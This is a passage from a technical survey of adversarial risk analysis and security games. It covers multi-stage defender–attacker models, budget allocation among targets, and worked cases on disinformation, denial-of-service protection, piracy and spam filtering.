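| 4 | 286 | 8 trillion | 10 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10 quadrillion | 43 days | 44 hours |

Without the formulas, full enumeration took 26 minutes for two battlefields and was infeasible for three. Budget allocation found the best deployment in all four cases and in 102 further runs with four battlefields. In 144 runs with other values, it always chose a deployment with at least 95% of the best achievable utility. Its running time grew about tenfold with each of the last two battlefields added, partly because it has to try every option at least a few times.

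El-Amine also compared budget allocation with a greedy search, which Banks, Rios and Rios Insua had used for a railway operator. A greedy search starts from a random defence, changes one element at a time, keeps any improvement, and restarts from other random points. On the game with four battlefields, both methods found the same deployment, but the greedy search took 56 hours and budget allocation took about 5 hours on average. Part of that gap arises because El-Amine used 100 samples for every candidate the greedy search tried.

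Neither paper compares budget allocation and APS on the same problem, so their running times are not comparable. El-Amine suggests using APS to find promising regions of a very large decision space, then budget allocation to choose within those regions.

In *Adversarial risk analysis for bi-agent influence diagrams*, González-Ortega, Ríos Insua and Cano (2019) set out an earlier ARA algorithm that handles sequences of decisions, some of them simultaneous. Camacho and colleagues describe it as suited to discrete problems, where the computer can work out each step exactly. In a single-stage game with few options, only the uncertainty about the attacker needs to be simulated, because the rest can be summed exactly.

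In a security game, the defender can find her best deployment without searching through all of them. With a fixed forecast, her expected utility is a constant plus the sum of π_D(t) · Δ_D(t) over the targets she covers, where Δ_D(t) is what coverage saves her at target t. With ten guards who can each protect any one of 100 targets, she calculates 100 products and covers the ten targets with the largest. The forecast also takes little computation, because each imagined attacker compares only 100 targets.

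If a guard's route covers several targets at once, she has to find the set of routes with the largest total, which can be hard. *The Mysteries of Security Games* shows that, for any collection of feasible deployments, a fast method for finding the best one under any weights on the targets gives a fast method for computing the equilibria, and vice versa. The ARA defender has to solve this problem only once, because she has a single forecast and so a single set of weights. If the attacker can see her deployment, the forecast changes with each deployment she considers, and she can no longer use the same weights throughout.

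## Games with several stages

Some conflicts last several rounds. Police patrol an airport every day, for example, and a hacker who fails once can try again. The defender's best plan then depends on what each side learns between rounds. Camacho and colleagues extend their single-stage algorithm to a repeated simultaneous game, and to any order of decisions that a bi-agent influence diagram can represent.

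### Two rounds with no news in between

In round t of the repeated game, the defender chooses d_t, the attacker chooses a_t, and an outcome s_t follows. In the basic version, each side remembers its own first choice but learns neither the other's choice nor the first outcome before the second round. For example, a company might set traps in its network twice a year while an intruder plants hidden code, with neither finding the other's work until an audit in December.

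The defender's utility, u_D(d_1, d_2, s_1, s_2), can depend on both rounds. The first outcome can also change the probabilities of the second-round outcomes, since a damaged target may be easier to hit. The defender needs the outcome probabilities p_D(s_1 | d_1, a_1) and p_D(s_2 | d_2, s_1, a_2), and forecasts of the two attacks, π_D(a_1) and π_D(a_2 | a_1). The second forecast depends on the first attack because the attacker remembers it, even though the defender did not see it.

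She solves her problem from the end:

1. Average her utility over the second outcome, s_2.
2. Average the result over the second attack, using π_D(a_2 | a_1).
3. Average over the first outcome, s_1.
4. Average over the first attack, using π_D(a_1). This leaves an expected utility for each pair (d_1, d_2).
5. For each d_1, find the best d_2 and store it as d_2*(d_1).
6. Choose the d_1 with the highest remaining expected utility.

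Steps 1 to 4 each remove an uncertainty by averaging, and steps 5 and 6 each remove a decision by picking the best option. Both operations come from Ross Shachter's 1986 method for influence diagrams with a single decision maker. Because the defender learns nothing between the rounds, she could choose d_1 and d_2 together. Camacho and colleagues keep the steps separate partly because the attacker's problem has the same form, and his best second attack after each possible first attack gives π_D(a_2 | a_1).

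To get the forecasts, the computer draws attackers from her distributions for his utilities, his outcome probabilities and his beliefs about her two choices, and solves each attacker's problem by working backwards. APS replaces steps 1 to 5 with one sampling run for each d_1, and step 6 with another. Camacho and colleagues call each replacement a reduction and prove that a game with n rounds takes n reductions for each side. With two rounds, both of his reductions come before either of hers, because she has to average over both attacks before she can compare her defences.

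### Learning from the first attack

A defender usually finds out where the first attack fell. Suppose she plays the two-target game twice with one guard, and the targets are worth 3 and 1 in both rounds. She thinks the attacker is equally likely to be either of two types. One type strikes target 1 with probability 0.8 in each round, and the other with probability 0.1. Her forecast probability of an attack on target 1 in the first round is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, which is above the threshold of 0.25, so she guards target 1.

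If he then strikes target 2, she revises the probabilities of the types by Bayes' rule. The type that prefers target 1 strikes target 2 with probability 0.2 and the other type with probability 0.9, so her probability that he is the first type falls from 0.5 to 0.1/0.55 = 0.18. Her new probability that he strikes target 1 next is 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.23, so she moves the guard to target 2.

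| First strike | Probability | New forecast for target 1 | Guard in round two | Expected loss in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0.45 | 0.72 | Target 1 | 0.28 |
| Target 2 | 0.55 | 0.23 | Target 2 | 0.68 |

She expects to lose 0.55 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, for a total of 1.05. If she learned nothing between the rounds, she would guard target 1 both times and expect to lose 1.10. The saving is small because a single strike is weak evidence of the attacker's type. Over a long series she would become almost certain of the type, and the saving would approach 0.30 a round, because she would lose 0.3 a round instead of 0.9 by guarding target 2 against the type that prefers it.

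In the influence diagram, the defender's news of the first attack is an arrow from a_1 to d_2. She now finds the best d_2 for each a_1 before she averages over a_1. An average of the best results is never lower than the best average, so by her own forecast the news cannot make her worse off if she gives up nothing to get it. She gives up nothing in round one, because she sees which target the attacker struck wherever she placed the guard. If only a guard at the target could recognise the attacker, she would have a reason to place the guard where it would learn the most.

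The example assumes that each type makes a new choice in every round, like an attacker whose opportunities vary. The 0.8 could instead represent her uncertainty about an attacker with fixed preferences, as the shares in the marshals case did. After one strike on target 2, she would then know that he prefers it, and her forecast for target 1 would fall to zero. The same strike can therefore justify anything from a small revision to complete certainty, depending on how stable she thinks his habits are.

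The published steps leave out this kind of learning. For each possible first attack, Camacho and colleagues draw new attackers from the original distributions and compute those attackers' second attacks. So the second forecast reflects any change the first attack made to the attacker's situation, such as using up his money, but not what the attack reveals about the sort of attacker he is. In the two-target game, the forecast would stay at 0.45. To get 0.23, the analyst has to draw each attacker once, work out his choices in both rounds, and keep only the draws whose first choice matches the observed attack. This takes many draws if the attacker has many options, because with 100 equally likely first attacks, only about one draw in a hundred would match.

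### Striking the lesser target first

An attacker who knows how the defender learns can mislead her. He first strikes target 2 while the guard is at target 1, and gains 1. She then moves the guard to target 2, and he strikes target 1 and gains 3. She loses 4 in all, nearly four times what she expected. He gives up nothing by misleading her, because target 2 is his best strike while the guard is at target 1.

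| Defender's plan | Expected loss if the forecast is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Guard target 1, then follow the revised forecast | 1.05 | 4 |
| Guard target 1 in both rounds | 1.10 | 2 |
| Guard target 1 with probability 0.75 in each round | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Following the forecast reduces the defender's loss by 0.05 compared with leaving the guard at target 1, but it doubles her worst-case loss. Her earlier conclusion that free news cannot hurt her relied on the forecast, which did not include an attacker trying to influence her.

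She can add one. Suppose she gives probability r to a deceiver who strikes target 2 and then target 1, and divides the rest equally between the two original types. The original types together have a 0.55 chance of striking target 2 first, and a 0.125 chance of striking target 2 and then target 1. After a first strike on target 2, her forecast for target 1 is

[r + 0.125(1 − r)] / [r + 0.55(1 − r)]

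which is above 0.25 whenever r is more than 1/61, or about 1.6%. Unless she is more than 98% sure that she does not face such an attacker, she should leave the guard where it is. The threshold is so low because the benefit of moving the guard is tiny and a mistake costs 3. With stronger evidence about his type, or with targets closer in value, she would need a higher probability of deception before ignoring what she had seen.

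With two targets, it is simple to add a deceptive attacker by hand. To derive the feint from the attacker's decision problem, the defender has to model how he thinks his first strike will affect her next defence. The basic repeated game does not allow this, because she sees nothing between rounds. A diagram with an arrow from a_1 to d_2 allows it, but only if the analyst supplies a belief about d_2 that depends on a_1. Camacho and colleagues start from non-informative beliefs about the defender's choices. Under those beliefs, the attacker's first strike does not affect where he expects the guard next, so he has no reason to feint.

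### Any order of decisions

In general, the two sides may have different numbers of decisions, and each may see only some of the other's choices. The algorithm of Camacho and colleagues covers any such game if its diagram has no loops and each side's decisions lie in sequence on a path that ends at that side's utility. Two decisions are simultaneous if no chain of arrows joins them. After the usual split into two diagrams, the algorithm works as follows.

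1. Take the defender's last unsolved decision and find the uncertainties that she must average over before making it.
2. If she has probabilities for all of them, solve the decision by APS for every situation she could be in, and store the results.
3. If one of them is an attack she has not yet forecast, solve the attacker's last unsolved decision for many drawn attackers, store their choices as the forecast, and return to step 1.
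4. Stop when she has no unsolved decisions.

The arrows therefore determine the order in which the computer solves the decisions. In Camacho and colleagues' disinformation example, the attacker learns about the defender's first investment, and the defender sees his campaign before she reacts. The computer solves her reaction first, then his campaign, his preparations, and finally her first investment.

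When the computer solves one of the defender's decisions, it replaces the attacker's non-informative belief about that decision with one centred on her best choice, allowing for some uncertainty. This matters only if the computer solves her decision before his, as in the disinformation example, where he expects her to react more or less optimally. In the repeated game without news, the computer solves all his decisions before hers, so the initial beliefs determine the whole forecast. An analyst who uses the algorithm on simultaneous rounds should choose those beliefs carefully and vary them.

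Shachter listed influence diagrams with several decision makers as a major open problem. According to Camacho and colleagues, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch gave an algorithm in 2003 for finding Nash equilibria in discrete diagrams under common knowledge. The 2019 algorithm of González-Ortega and colleagues applies Shachter's exact operations to ARA, so it too is limited to discrete problems. Camacho and colleagues describe their method as the first general solution because it also handles continuous quantities.

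The two ARA algorithms also treat evidence differently. When a decision maker has only indirect evidence of what she wants to know, such as a strike that is evidence of the attacker's type, Shachter's method reverses an arrow by Bayes' rule. This requires dividing by the overall probability of the evidence, which takes a sum or an integral to compute. APS can skip the division. After a first strike on target 2, the unscaled losses in round two are 0.425 with the guard at target 1 and 0.375 with the guard at target 2. Dividing both by the strike's probability, 0.55, gives 0.77 and 0.68, so guarding target 2 is still better. Skipping the division helps most when the evidence is a continuous measurement or depends on many other quantities.

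### How the cost grows

Each extra round multiplies the number of situations the computer has to consider. If both sides choose among 100 options and see each other's choices after every round, there are 10,000 possible histories before round two and 100 million before round three. The two-target game has four possibilities in each round, so there are 262,144 histories before round ten.

An analyst can often merge histories. In the guard example, the next forecast depends only on how many past strikes fell on target 1. Before round ten there are ten possible counts, so the defender needs ten forecasts instead of 262,144. This shortcut fails if the order of the attacks matters, as it does with a deceiver.

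When quantities are continuous, there are infinitely many possible histories, so Camacho and colleagues solve the problem on a grid and interpolate. In the disinformation example, the defender knows three quantities when she reacts. With 21 values of each, the grid has 9,261 points, and each point needs a separate APS run. For the attacker's campaign, they solve the problems of 100 attackers at each of 1,681 points. If another round added three more quantities to what the defender knows, her grid would grow to about 86 million points.

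Neural networks fill in the values between the grid points. One network learns the defender's best expected utility in each situation, and others learn the distributions of the attacker's choices and of his expected utility. For the defender's later decisions, the computer needs to store only the value of the best choice, because she can work out the choice itself when she reaches that stage. It also has to store the distribution of the attacker's choices, which is her forecast of what he will do.

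Camacho and colleagues test each network on a fifth of the grid points, held out from training. This checks the fit at one stage, but errors in later stages also carry into every earlier one. Their proof that the algorithm finds the best policy covers the exact reductions, not the networks. They acknowledge that the method becomes burdensome with many stages, although computers can process the grid points in parallel. For future work, they suggest placing more points where the values change quickly or the network's predictions are uncertain. They also note that a simple linear regression would show more clearly than a network which quantities drive the advice, though with some loss of accuracy.

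### Protecting, being attacked and recovering

In many conflicts the defender can move again after the attack to repair the damage. Rios and Rios Insua study a sequence in which she chooses a protection d_1, the attacker sees it and chooses an action a, an outcome s follows, and she chooses a recovery d_2. They cite an application to ships facing pirates off Somalia.

The recovery is the easiest decision because there is nothing left to forecast. She has seen s, so she picks the d_2 with the highest u_D(d_1, s, d_2), written d_2*(d_1, s). The value of a protection against a given attack is then

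ψ_D(d_1, a) = Σ_s u_D(d_1, s, d_2*(d_1, s)) · p_D(s | d_1, a)

and she chooses the d_1 that maximises Σ_a p_D(a | d_1) · ψ_D(d_1, a).

Game theory uses the same backward steps but assumes common knowledge, so the attacker predicts the defender's recovery exactly and she predicts his attack exactly. In ARA she instead repeatedly draws his utilities, his outcome probabilities and his belief about her recovery, P_A(d_2 | d_1, a, s), and counts how often each attack is best. Rios and Rios Insua point out that this belief is the hard input to assess, for the same reason that his belief about a hidden defence is hard to assess in the single-stage game.

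The belief can determine whether she should protect herself at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack on a power company causes an outage that costs the company 10, or 4 if it sends emergency crews, who cost 3. The company should send them, since 4 plus 3 is less than 10. An attack costs the attacker 2.5, and he gains whatever the outage costs the company. The attack succeeds with probability 0.5, or 0.2 if the company has paid 1 for protection.

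If the attacker knows about the crews, an attack on the unprotected company is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to him, which is less than the attack costs him. In equilibrium he stays away and the company spends nothing. Suppose instead that he thinks the crews will come with probability p. The attack is then worth 5 − 3p to him, so he goes ahead if p is below 0.83. If the company treats every value of p as equally likely, it forecasts an attack with probability 0.83 and an average loss of 0.83 × 0.5 × 7 = 2.9 without protection. If it protects itself, an attack is worth at most 2 to him and he stays away, so the company loses only the 1 it spends on protection.

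The equilibrium and ARA therefore give opposite advice. Camacho and colleagues' rule for updating beliefs would bring ARA close to the equilibrium, because it centres the attacker's belief on the company's best recovery. That is reasonable if the crews are well known but risky otherwise. The company should protect itself if it thinks the probability of an attack without protection is above 0.29. It might do better to publicise the crews, since the ability to recover deters only attackers who know about it.

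### Hiding a weakness while moving defences

Other facts, such as which sites are vulnerable, are better kept secret. A visible defence can give them away, because an attacker who sees a new guard at a site may infer that the site needed one. Rios and Rios Insua model this as a sequential game in which the defender knows a private fact v and the attacker revises his belief about v after seeing her defence d.

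Game theorists call this a signalling game. In equilibrium, the attacker's revised belief has to fit the strategy that the defender actually uses, and both sides have to know the belief he started from. ARA keeps Bayes' rule but takes every term from her uncertainty about him:

P_A(v | d) ∝ P_A(v) · P_A(d | v)

Here P_A(v) is her estimate of his initial belief about v, and P_A(d | v) is what she thinks he would expect a defender in position v to do. To assess P_A(d | v), she solves her own problem as he would see it, which brings back the regress.

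In their example, the defender has divided her defences equally between two sites. The attacker knows the total but not how she has divided it. She can move some from one site to the other, and he will see how much she moves. He then strikes one site with everything he has, and that site survives with a probability equal to its share of the defences. If he knew the shares, her best choice would be to keep them equal, and the site he struck would survive with probability 0.50.

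But she believes that he overestimates Site 1. She thinks his initial average estimate of its share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8. She also assumes that he reasons about why she moved her defences. To end the regress, she assumes he thinks she expects him to strike whichever site he believes is weaker, without learning anything from the transfer.

The computer draws 5,000 attackers. For each attacker, it draws 5,000 possible starting shares and works out the transfer he would expect from each. It then estimates the starting share he infers from the transfer he has seen by averaging the starting shares whose expected transfers match it. The multi-stage algorithm lacks this conditioning step. The attacker strikes Site 1 if he thinks it now has less than half of the defences.

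The best transfer moves 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2. The table compares it with two alternatives, using survival chances calculated from the shares and the forecasts.

| Transfer | Share at Site 1 | Share at Site 2 | Forecast of a strike on Site 1 | Chance that the attacked site survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% from Site 1 to Site 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | Any | 0.50 |
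| 15% from Site 2 to Site 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

After the best transfer, she expects him to strike the stronger site with probability 0.94, mainly because seeing defences leave Site 1 convinces him that it had plenty. If he learned nothing from the transfer, he would subtract 0.15 from an estimate that averages 0.65 and be equally likely to strike either site, so the transfer would gain her nothing. Her best transfer would then be 7.5%, with a survival chance of only 0.54. Even when he does draw the inference, she cannot move much more than the original best transfer, because he would conclude that Site 1 was now the weaker one, and the forecast probability of a strike there would rise sharply.

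Moving defences the other way, to Site 1, also helps the defender a little. The attacker sees them arrive, revises his estimate of what was there before, and becomes more likely to strike Site 1, which is now better defended.

Rios and Rios Insua reject the equilibrium solution because it requires the attacker's beliefs about the shares to be common knowledge. In this game those beliefs don't affect the equilibrium value. The two shares always add up to one, so the attacker can hold the defender to 0.50 by tossing a coin, and she can guarantee herself 0.50 by making the shares equal. The extra 0.13 therefore comes entirely from exploiting a mistake she expects him to make.

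The transfer beats equal shares as long as the probability of a strike on Site 1 is below 0.5, which is well above her forecast of 0.06. The main danger is a leak, because an attacker who knew the original shares would see that Site 1 was down to 0.35 and strike it. If she thinks he knows them with probability x, her survival chance is about 0.63 − 0.28x, which is still better than 0.50 if x is below about 0.47.

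## What the models say about allocating defences

Planners usually divide a fixed budget among sites, between prevention and repair, or between protection plans of different strengths. Equilibrium models give the clearest general rules for doing this, and most of the worked examples come from the ARA literature.

### Dividing a budget among targets

Suppose a city has two guards and five sites, worth 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1 to both sides. As in the two-target game, the defender guards the most valuable sites so that the attacker expects the same gain from each. If that gain is E, she covers each of these sites with probability c = 1 − E/v, where v is the site's value. A site worth less than E needs no guard, because the attacker expects to gain more from the guarded sites.

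| Value of the site | Coverage with two guards | Coverage with three guards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's expected gain | 2.35 | 1.08 |

The site worth 2 stays unguarded until the third guard lowers E below 2. Dividing the two guards in proportion to value gives the attacker 3.08 at the sites worth 8 and 5, nearly a third more than the levelled plan, although it looks fairer. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed this problem in 2007 for a government with a limited budget against terrorism.

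Leaving minor sites unguarded is hard to justify in public, and a planner may worry that some attackers have odd preferences, but that worry has to be strong to change the plan. Taking a little guard time from the three main sites raises the loss there by 2.35 per unit of time, while the same time at the site worth 1 prevents a loss of at most 1. Guarding that site reduces the expected loss only if she expects at least about 70% of attacks to fall on it whatever she does. For the site worth 2, the threshold is 54%.

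Guards do nothing about fires and floods. Suppose that instead of a third guard, the city could pay for an emergency team that cuts the damage from any disaster, deliberate or not, by 30%. The guard saves 1.27 per attack and the team saves 0.71, but if the city expects an attack only once in ten years, the guard's advantage is worth 0.057 a year. The team makes up for that if accidents cause more than about 0.19 of damage a year on average, as a 2% annual chance of a fire that destroys the most valuable site would.

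In 2007, Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier studied how to balance defences against terrorism and natural disasters when the attacker also chooses how much effort to make. More protection may discourage him, or it may lead him to try harder to make up for his lower chance of success. If he tries harder, defences against terrorism become less valuable compared with defences against natural disasters.

### A disinformation campaign

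Camacho and colleagues test their algorithm on the most detailed recent case in the ARA literature. A state of 180,000 citizens faces an opponent who can spread disinformation that leaves people likely to catch an illness, so the damage takes the form of hospital patients. The figures are illustrative assumptions.

The state first decides how much of a $400 million budget to spend on proactive defence, on top of a minimum programme that costs $15 million. At the same time, the opponent decides how much of $380 million to spend on preparing a more effective campaign. He then sees the state's proactive spending and chooses the intensity of the campaign, from 0 (no attack) to 1. The state sees the campaign and decides how much of another $200 million to spend on countering it.

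Write d_1 and d_2 for the shares of the two budgets that the state spends, a_1 for the share that the opponent spends on preparation, and a_2 for the intensity. Camacho and colleagues describe the effects with two random quantities. The degree to which the state recognises the campaign, s_1, lies between 0 and 1 and has the average

a_2 · (d_1 + 1) / (a_1 + 1.2)

or just under 1 if the formula gives more. Even a state that has spent nothing recognises a full-strength campaign to a degree of 0.83 on average if the opponent has not prepared. The number of patients, s_2, is on average

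180,000 · a_2 · (a_2 − 0.9 · s_1 · d_2)

and never less than zero. Each patient costs the state $5,000. Its hospitals can take 125,000, and each patient beyond that costs another $20,000 in private care.

Spending the whole reactive budget prevents at most 162,000 · a_2 · s_1 people from becoming patients. If the hospitals can cope, the saving covers the $200 million spent only when a_2 · s_1 is above 0.25. The state should therefore react to a campaign of intensity 0.6 only if it has recognised the campaign to a degree of at least 0.41. Above an intensity of 0.83, a campaign can overwhelm the hospitals. Each patient avoided above capacity saves $25,000, so reacting is then worthwhile even with poor recognition. At intensity 0.9 and recognition 0.2, the best choice is to spend about 71% of the reactive budget, just enough to bring the number of patients down to the hospitals' capacity.

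The state forecasts the campaign by assuming that the opponent estimates the outcomes roughly as it does, with some extra uncertainty, and expects the state to spend about 70% of its proactive budget. Nearly all the simulated opponents spend nothing on preparation, and a few spend everything. An unprepared opponent then attacks at full strength if the state's proactive share is below about 0.6, and does not attack if it is well above that. The more an opponent has prepared, the more the state has to spend to deter him.

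The recommended proactive share is 0.7, or $280 million. On average, an opponent then attacks only if he has spent more than about 30% of his own budget. The state should spend nothing on its reaction if there is no campaign, and all of its remaining budget if there is a full-strength one.

The state's average total cost under the same assumptions explains the choice of 0.7. In the table below, the opponent attacks at full strength unless the spending deters him, and the state reacts with its whole reactive budget.

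| Proactive share | Cost if the opponent has not prepared ($ million) | Cost if he has prepared fully ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 | 880 |
| 0.2 | 385 | 820 |
| 0.5 | 505 | 770 |
| 0.7 | 295 (no attack) | 770 |

Against an unprepared opponent, the first $80 million of proactive spending pays for itself by improving recognition. Recognition is then almost complete, so further spending is wasted unless it is enough to deter him, and the worst choice is to stop just short of that amount. A fully prepared opponent attacks whether the defender spends 50% or 70% of the budget proactively, and the two results are almost equal. Nearly all the benefit of spending 70% rather than 50% therefore comes from deterring the unprepared opponent.

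The advice therefore depends on where deterrence begins and whether the opponent sees the spending, and the state cannot be sure of either. If the unprepared opponent attacked despite the 70% share, the state would pay $585 million, so a share of 0.7 is better than 0.2 against him only if the chance of this is below about 31%. If the spending were secret, the best share against an unprepared opponent who was going to attack would be about 0.2, so a state that follows the recommendation should make sure he knows about the programme.

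Camacho and colleagues tested two of their assumptions. They varied the factor 0.9 in the patient formula, which sets how well the reaction works, from 0.4 to 1.7. As it rose, the state had reason to react to more campaigns and sent fewer patients to private hospitals. They also made the state's preparation as effective as the opponent's, and then more effective. The opponent then gave up in more situations, but when he attacked he was less likely to choose a moderate campaign, because only a full-strength one could make up for his disadvantage. Zhuang and Bier's attacker can also respond to protection by giving up or by attacking harder.

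Both tests concern the second stage of the game, and Camacho and colleagues do not report how the 0.7 would change. They also did not vary the opponent's expectation that the state would spend about 70%. The model recommends about that share, so his belief is consistent with the state's choice, as in an equilibrium. An opponent who expected a weaker programme might prepare differently.

### Protection against denial-of-service attacks

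A distributed denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic from many computers until customers cannot reach it. Ekin and colleagues solve a case in which a firm fears that its only competitor will pay for such attacks to win its customers. The firm can subscribe to a cloud service that absorbs between 0 and 195 gigabits per second (gbps), in steps of 5. The competitor sees the protection and then chooses how many days to attempt an attack, from 0 to 30.

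Each attempt has a random strength, averaging 5 Gbps, and succeeds if it exceeds the protection. A successful attack shuts the site for four hours on average. The firm's market share is worth €1.5 million, and between five and eight days of outage would destroy all of it. The competitor gains whatever the firm loses. He pays €792 a day for the attack, and each attempt carries a 0.2% risk of detection, which would cost him about €2.4 million.

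| Protection (gbps) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average loss from a 30-day attack | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | €1.2 million | 30 days |
| 5 | 0.44 | €540,000 | Almost the same |
| 10 | 0.03 | €36,000 | A mixture of long and short attacks |
| 15 | 0.001 | €1,000 | No attack |

The forecasts come from Ekin and colleagues, and the other figures follow from their inputs. The recommended plan is 15 Gbps, the cheapest that deters the competitor. Larger plans have almost the same expected utility.

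The forecast changes where it does because of the competitor's daily costs and gains. An attempt costs him about €5,650, most of it from the risk of detection. The firm is unsure how strong he thinks the attacks are, how long he expects them to last and how quickly he thinks customers would leave. With 5 gbps of protection, he would expect an attempt to bring in more than it costs even if he is as pessimistic as the firm considers possible. With 15 gbps, he would expect it to bring in at most about €1,000 even if he is as optimistic as possible. With 10 gbps, the amount he expects could be anywhere from under €200 to over €10,000, so his decision depends on beliefs the firm cannot observe. Ekin and colleagues describe the same instability, in which small changes in the assumptions about the attacker produce large changes in his best attack.

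The forecast of the competitor's behaviour is a poor guide to how much each step of protection is worth. The first 5 gbps hardly changes what the competitor does, but it more than halves the damage. Going from 5 to 10 gbps saves up to another €500,000. Going from 10 to 15 completes the deterrence but can save only about €35,000, so it is worth buying only if the larger plan costs little more. A firm that could not afford 15 gbps would still get most of the benefit by buying 10, whatever the competitor did.

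Deterrence also requires that the attacker can see or discover the plan. Otherwise, protection works only by blocking attacks, and that last €35,000 is the only reason to choose 15 rather than 10.

### From the model to an organisation

Ekin and colleagues call this a real problem, and it simplifies an earlier study of a real type of client. In that study, *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues modelled a Spanish firm with 60 employees and 90 computers whose online services an attack might disrupt. They masked the data and reduced the number of issues for confidentiality, so an outsider cannot check the advice against the firm's situation. Ekin and colleagues do not say whether the firm bought the recommended plan.

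The disinformation case is further from practice because it has no client and its inputs are invented. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) also develops a method through examples. ARMOR and IRIS, which compute an equilibrium, are still the best-documented cases of agencies using a security game every day.

Rios Insua and colleagues explain that, in a firm like the one in their example, an ARA model would replace a standard method for managing cyber risk. Most of these methods use risk matrices, grids in which staff rate each threat's likelihood and severity in a few bands and read off an overall rating. Very different risks can end up with the same rating. In the denial-of-service case, a manager might rate an attack as likely and severe both with no protection and with the 5 gbps plan, although that plan saves more than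 €600,000. Few of these methods treat deliberate threats differently from accidents. Rios Insua and colleagues do credit them with extensive catalogues of threats and controls, which a modeller can use as a starting list.

Their framework adds the elements step by step. It starts from the firm's normal operating costs, then adds accidental threats, security controls, insurance and finally a deliberate attacker. The firm chooses a portfolio of controls e and an insurance policy i together, to maximise the expected utility of the total cost:

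normal costs + cost of e + premium for i + damage to each asset

The firm chooses its insurance and security controls together because better controls usually lower the premium. Unlike the other defences, insurance alone does not deter a competitor who would gain the customers that the firm loses, because a payout to the firm does not reduce his gain. Insurance can still be the better purchase against fires and broken equipment.

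The main practical difficulty is the amount of judgement required. The denial-of-service case covers one threat and one control, but it needs nine probability distributions about the competitor: two each for the length of his attacks, their strength and the rate at which customers leave, and one each for his risk of detection, the cost of detection and his attitude to risk. The firm also has to model its own losses. A business with 60 employees is unlikely to have anyone who can supply these figures with confidence. Rios Insua and colleagues used data where they were plentiful and expert judgement elsewhere, and the attacker's beliefs almost always have to be estimated by judgement.

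The result is also hard to explain. The recommendation of 0.7 in the disinformation case comes from several neural networks fitted to simulation output. An official who has to justify $280 million would probably find the four-row table of costs more useful than the networks, even though the table leaves out most of the uncertainty.

### Ships, police patrols, insiders and classifiers

Joshi and colleagues list earlier applications of ARA, including to international piracy, urban security and online surveillance by counter-terrorism agencies. The problems differ mainly in what the attacker knows when he acts.

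The piracy study by Sevillano, Ríos Insua and Rios (2012) has the same form as the power company's problem. A shipowner chooses how to protect the ship, the pirates decide whether to attack, and the owner then responds to any hijacking.

In 2016, Gil, Ríos Insua and Rios applied the method to dividing security resources across a city. Criminals can see patrols and move elsewhere, so the levelling argument applies. A planner who relied on last year's crime figures would send all the patrols to that year's worst district, and criminals could move to a neighbouring one.

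Joshi and colleagues study attacks by an organisation's own employees. Such an attacker may know the defences better than any outsider, so an analyst may have to treat controls as visible to him even if they would be secret from anyone else. He is also easier to deter, because he knows which controls exist.

Naveiro and colleagues also applied ARA in 2019 to protecting classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, from people who alter the items to deceive them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the messages reaching a spam filter are spam and that a certain word appears in 90% of spam and 10% of legitimate messages. A message with the word is then spam with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69, so a filter that blocks anything above 0.5 blocks it.

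Spammers can remove the word. The analyst forecasts how many will by simulating spammers with different gains from a delivered message and different costs of rewriting it, then counting those who do better by rewriting. If 60% do, 36% of spam still contains the word. The probability that a message is spam is then 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.08) = 0.47 if it contains the word, and 0.15 instead of 0.03 if it doesn't. The filter should stop blocking messages because of this word alone and look for evidence that is harder to disguise.

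Most work on manipulated inputs assumes common knowledge. Camacho and colleagues think this assumption is often invalid and expect ARA to be particularly relevant in this field. They say ARA will need faster algorithms for this, because classifiers must consider far more options than a firm choosing among 40 subscriptions.

### Using a model whose inputs are uncertain

As in the marshals case, a planner can usually rely more on the break-even point than on the forecast, because the break-even point depends only on the defender's own costs and outcome probabilities. For the state facing disinformation, the break-even point was a 31% chance that deterrence would fail. An official who could not defend an exact forecast may still be confident that the true figure is well above or well below the threshold.

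The ordering of sites is also fairly robust to errors in their values. If the planner with five sites had valued all of them at twice their true worth, her plan would not change, because only the ratios between values affect coverage. If she had valued the second site at 10 instead of 8, she would cover the three main sites with probabilities 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, and leave the two minor sites undefended as before. This 25% error would raise the attacker's best gain by about 6%, from 2.35 to 2.5. An error that changes the order of the sites, or puts a valuable one among the minor ones, does far more harm.

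The rule fails near a deterrence threshold. In the disinformation case, moving the proactive share from 0.7 to 0.5 saves $80 million, but if the unprepared opponent then attacks, the overall cost is $210 million higher. Where the attacker's choice can change abruptly like this, a planner should either set defences clearly beyond the expected threshold or spend only as much as would pay for itself without deterrence.

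Analysts can also use the models to value intelligence. Information has value only if it could change the decision, and its value is the average gain from changing it. In the marshals case, the authority would gain nothing from learning which of the two classes of group it faces, because marshals are the better choice against both.

Learning whether any such group exists could be valuable. If the authority puts the chance at only 40%, its best choice is to fly no marshals, which has an expected utility of 78.4. If intelligence could settle the question, the authority would fly marshals in the 40% of cases where a group exists, for a utility of 74, and save the cost in the other 60%, for 100. The average is 89.6, which is 11.2 higher than without the information. The marshals cost 20 on the same scale when nobody attacks, so an agency in that position could reasonably spend up to half their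 cost on finding out whether anyone is planning a hijacking.

By the same calculation, learning whether the opponent has prepared would give the state little reason to change its proactive share in the disinformation case. A share of 0.7 is best against an unprepared opponent and within about $1 million of the best against a fully prepared one. Here, by contrast, learning exactly how much spending deters him would be worth more. Each tenth of the budget costs $40 million, so if the state found that 0.6 was enough, it would save that amount whenever no campaign came.
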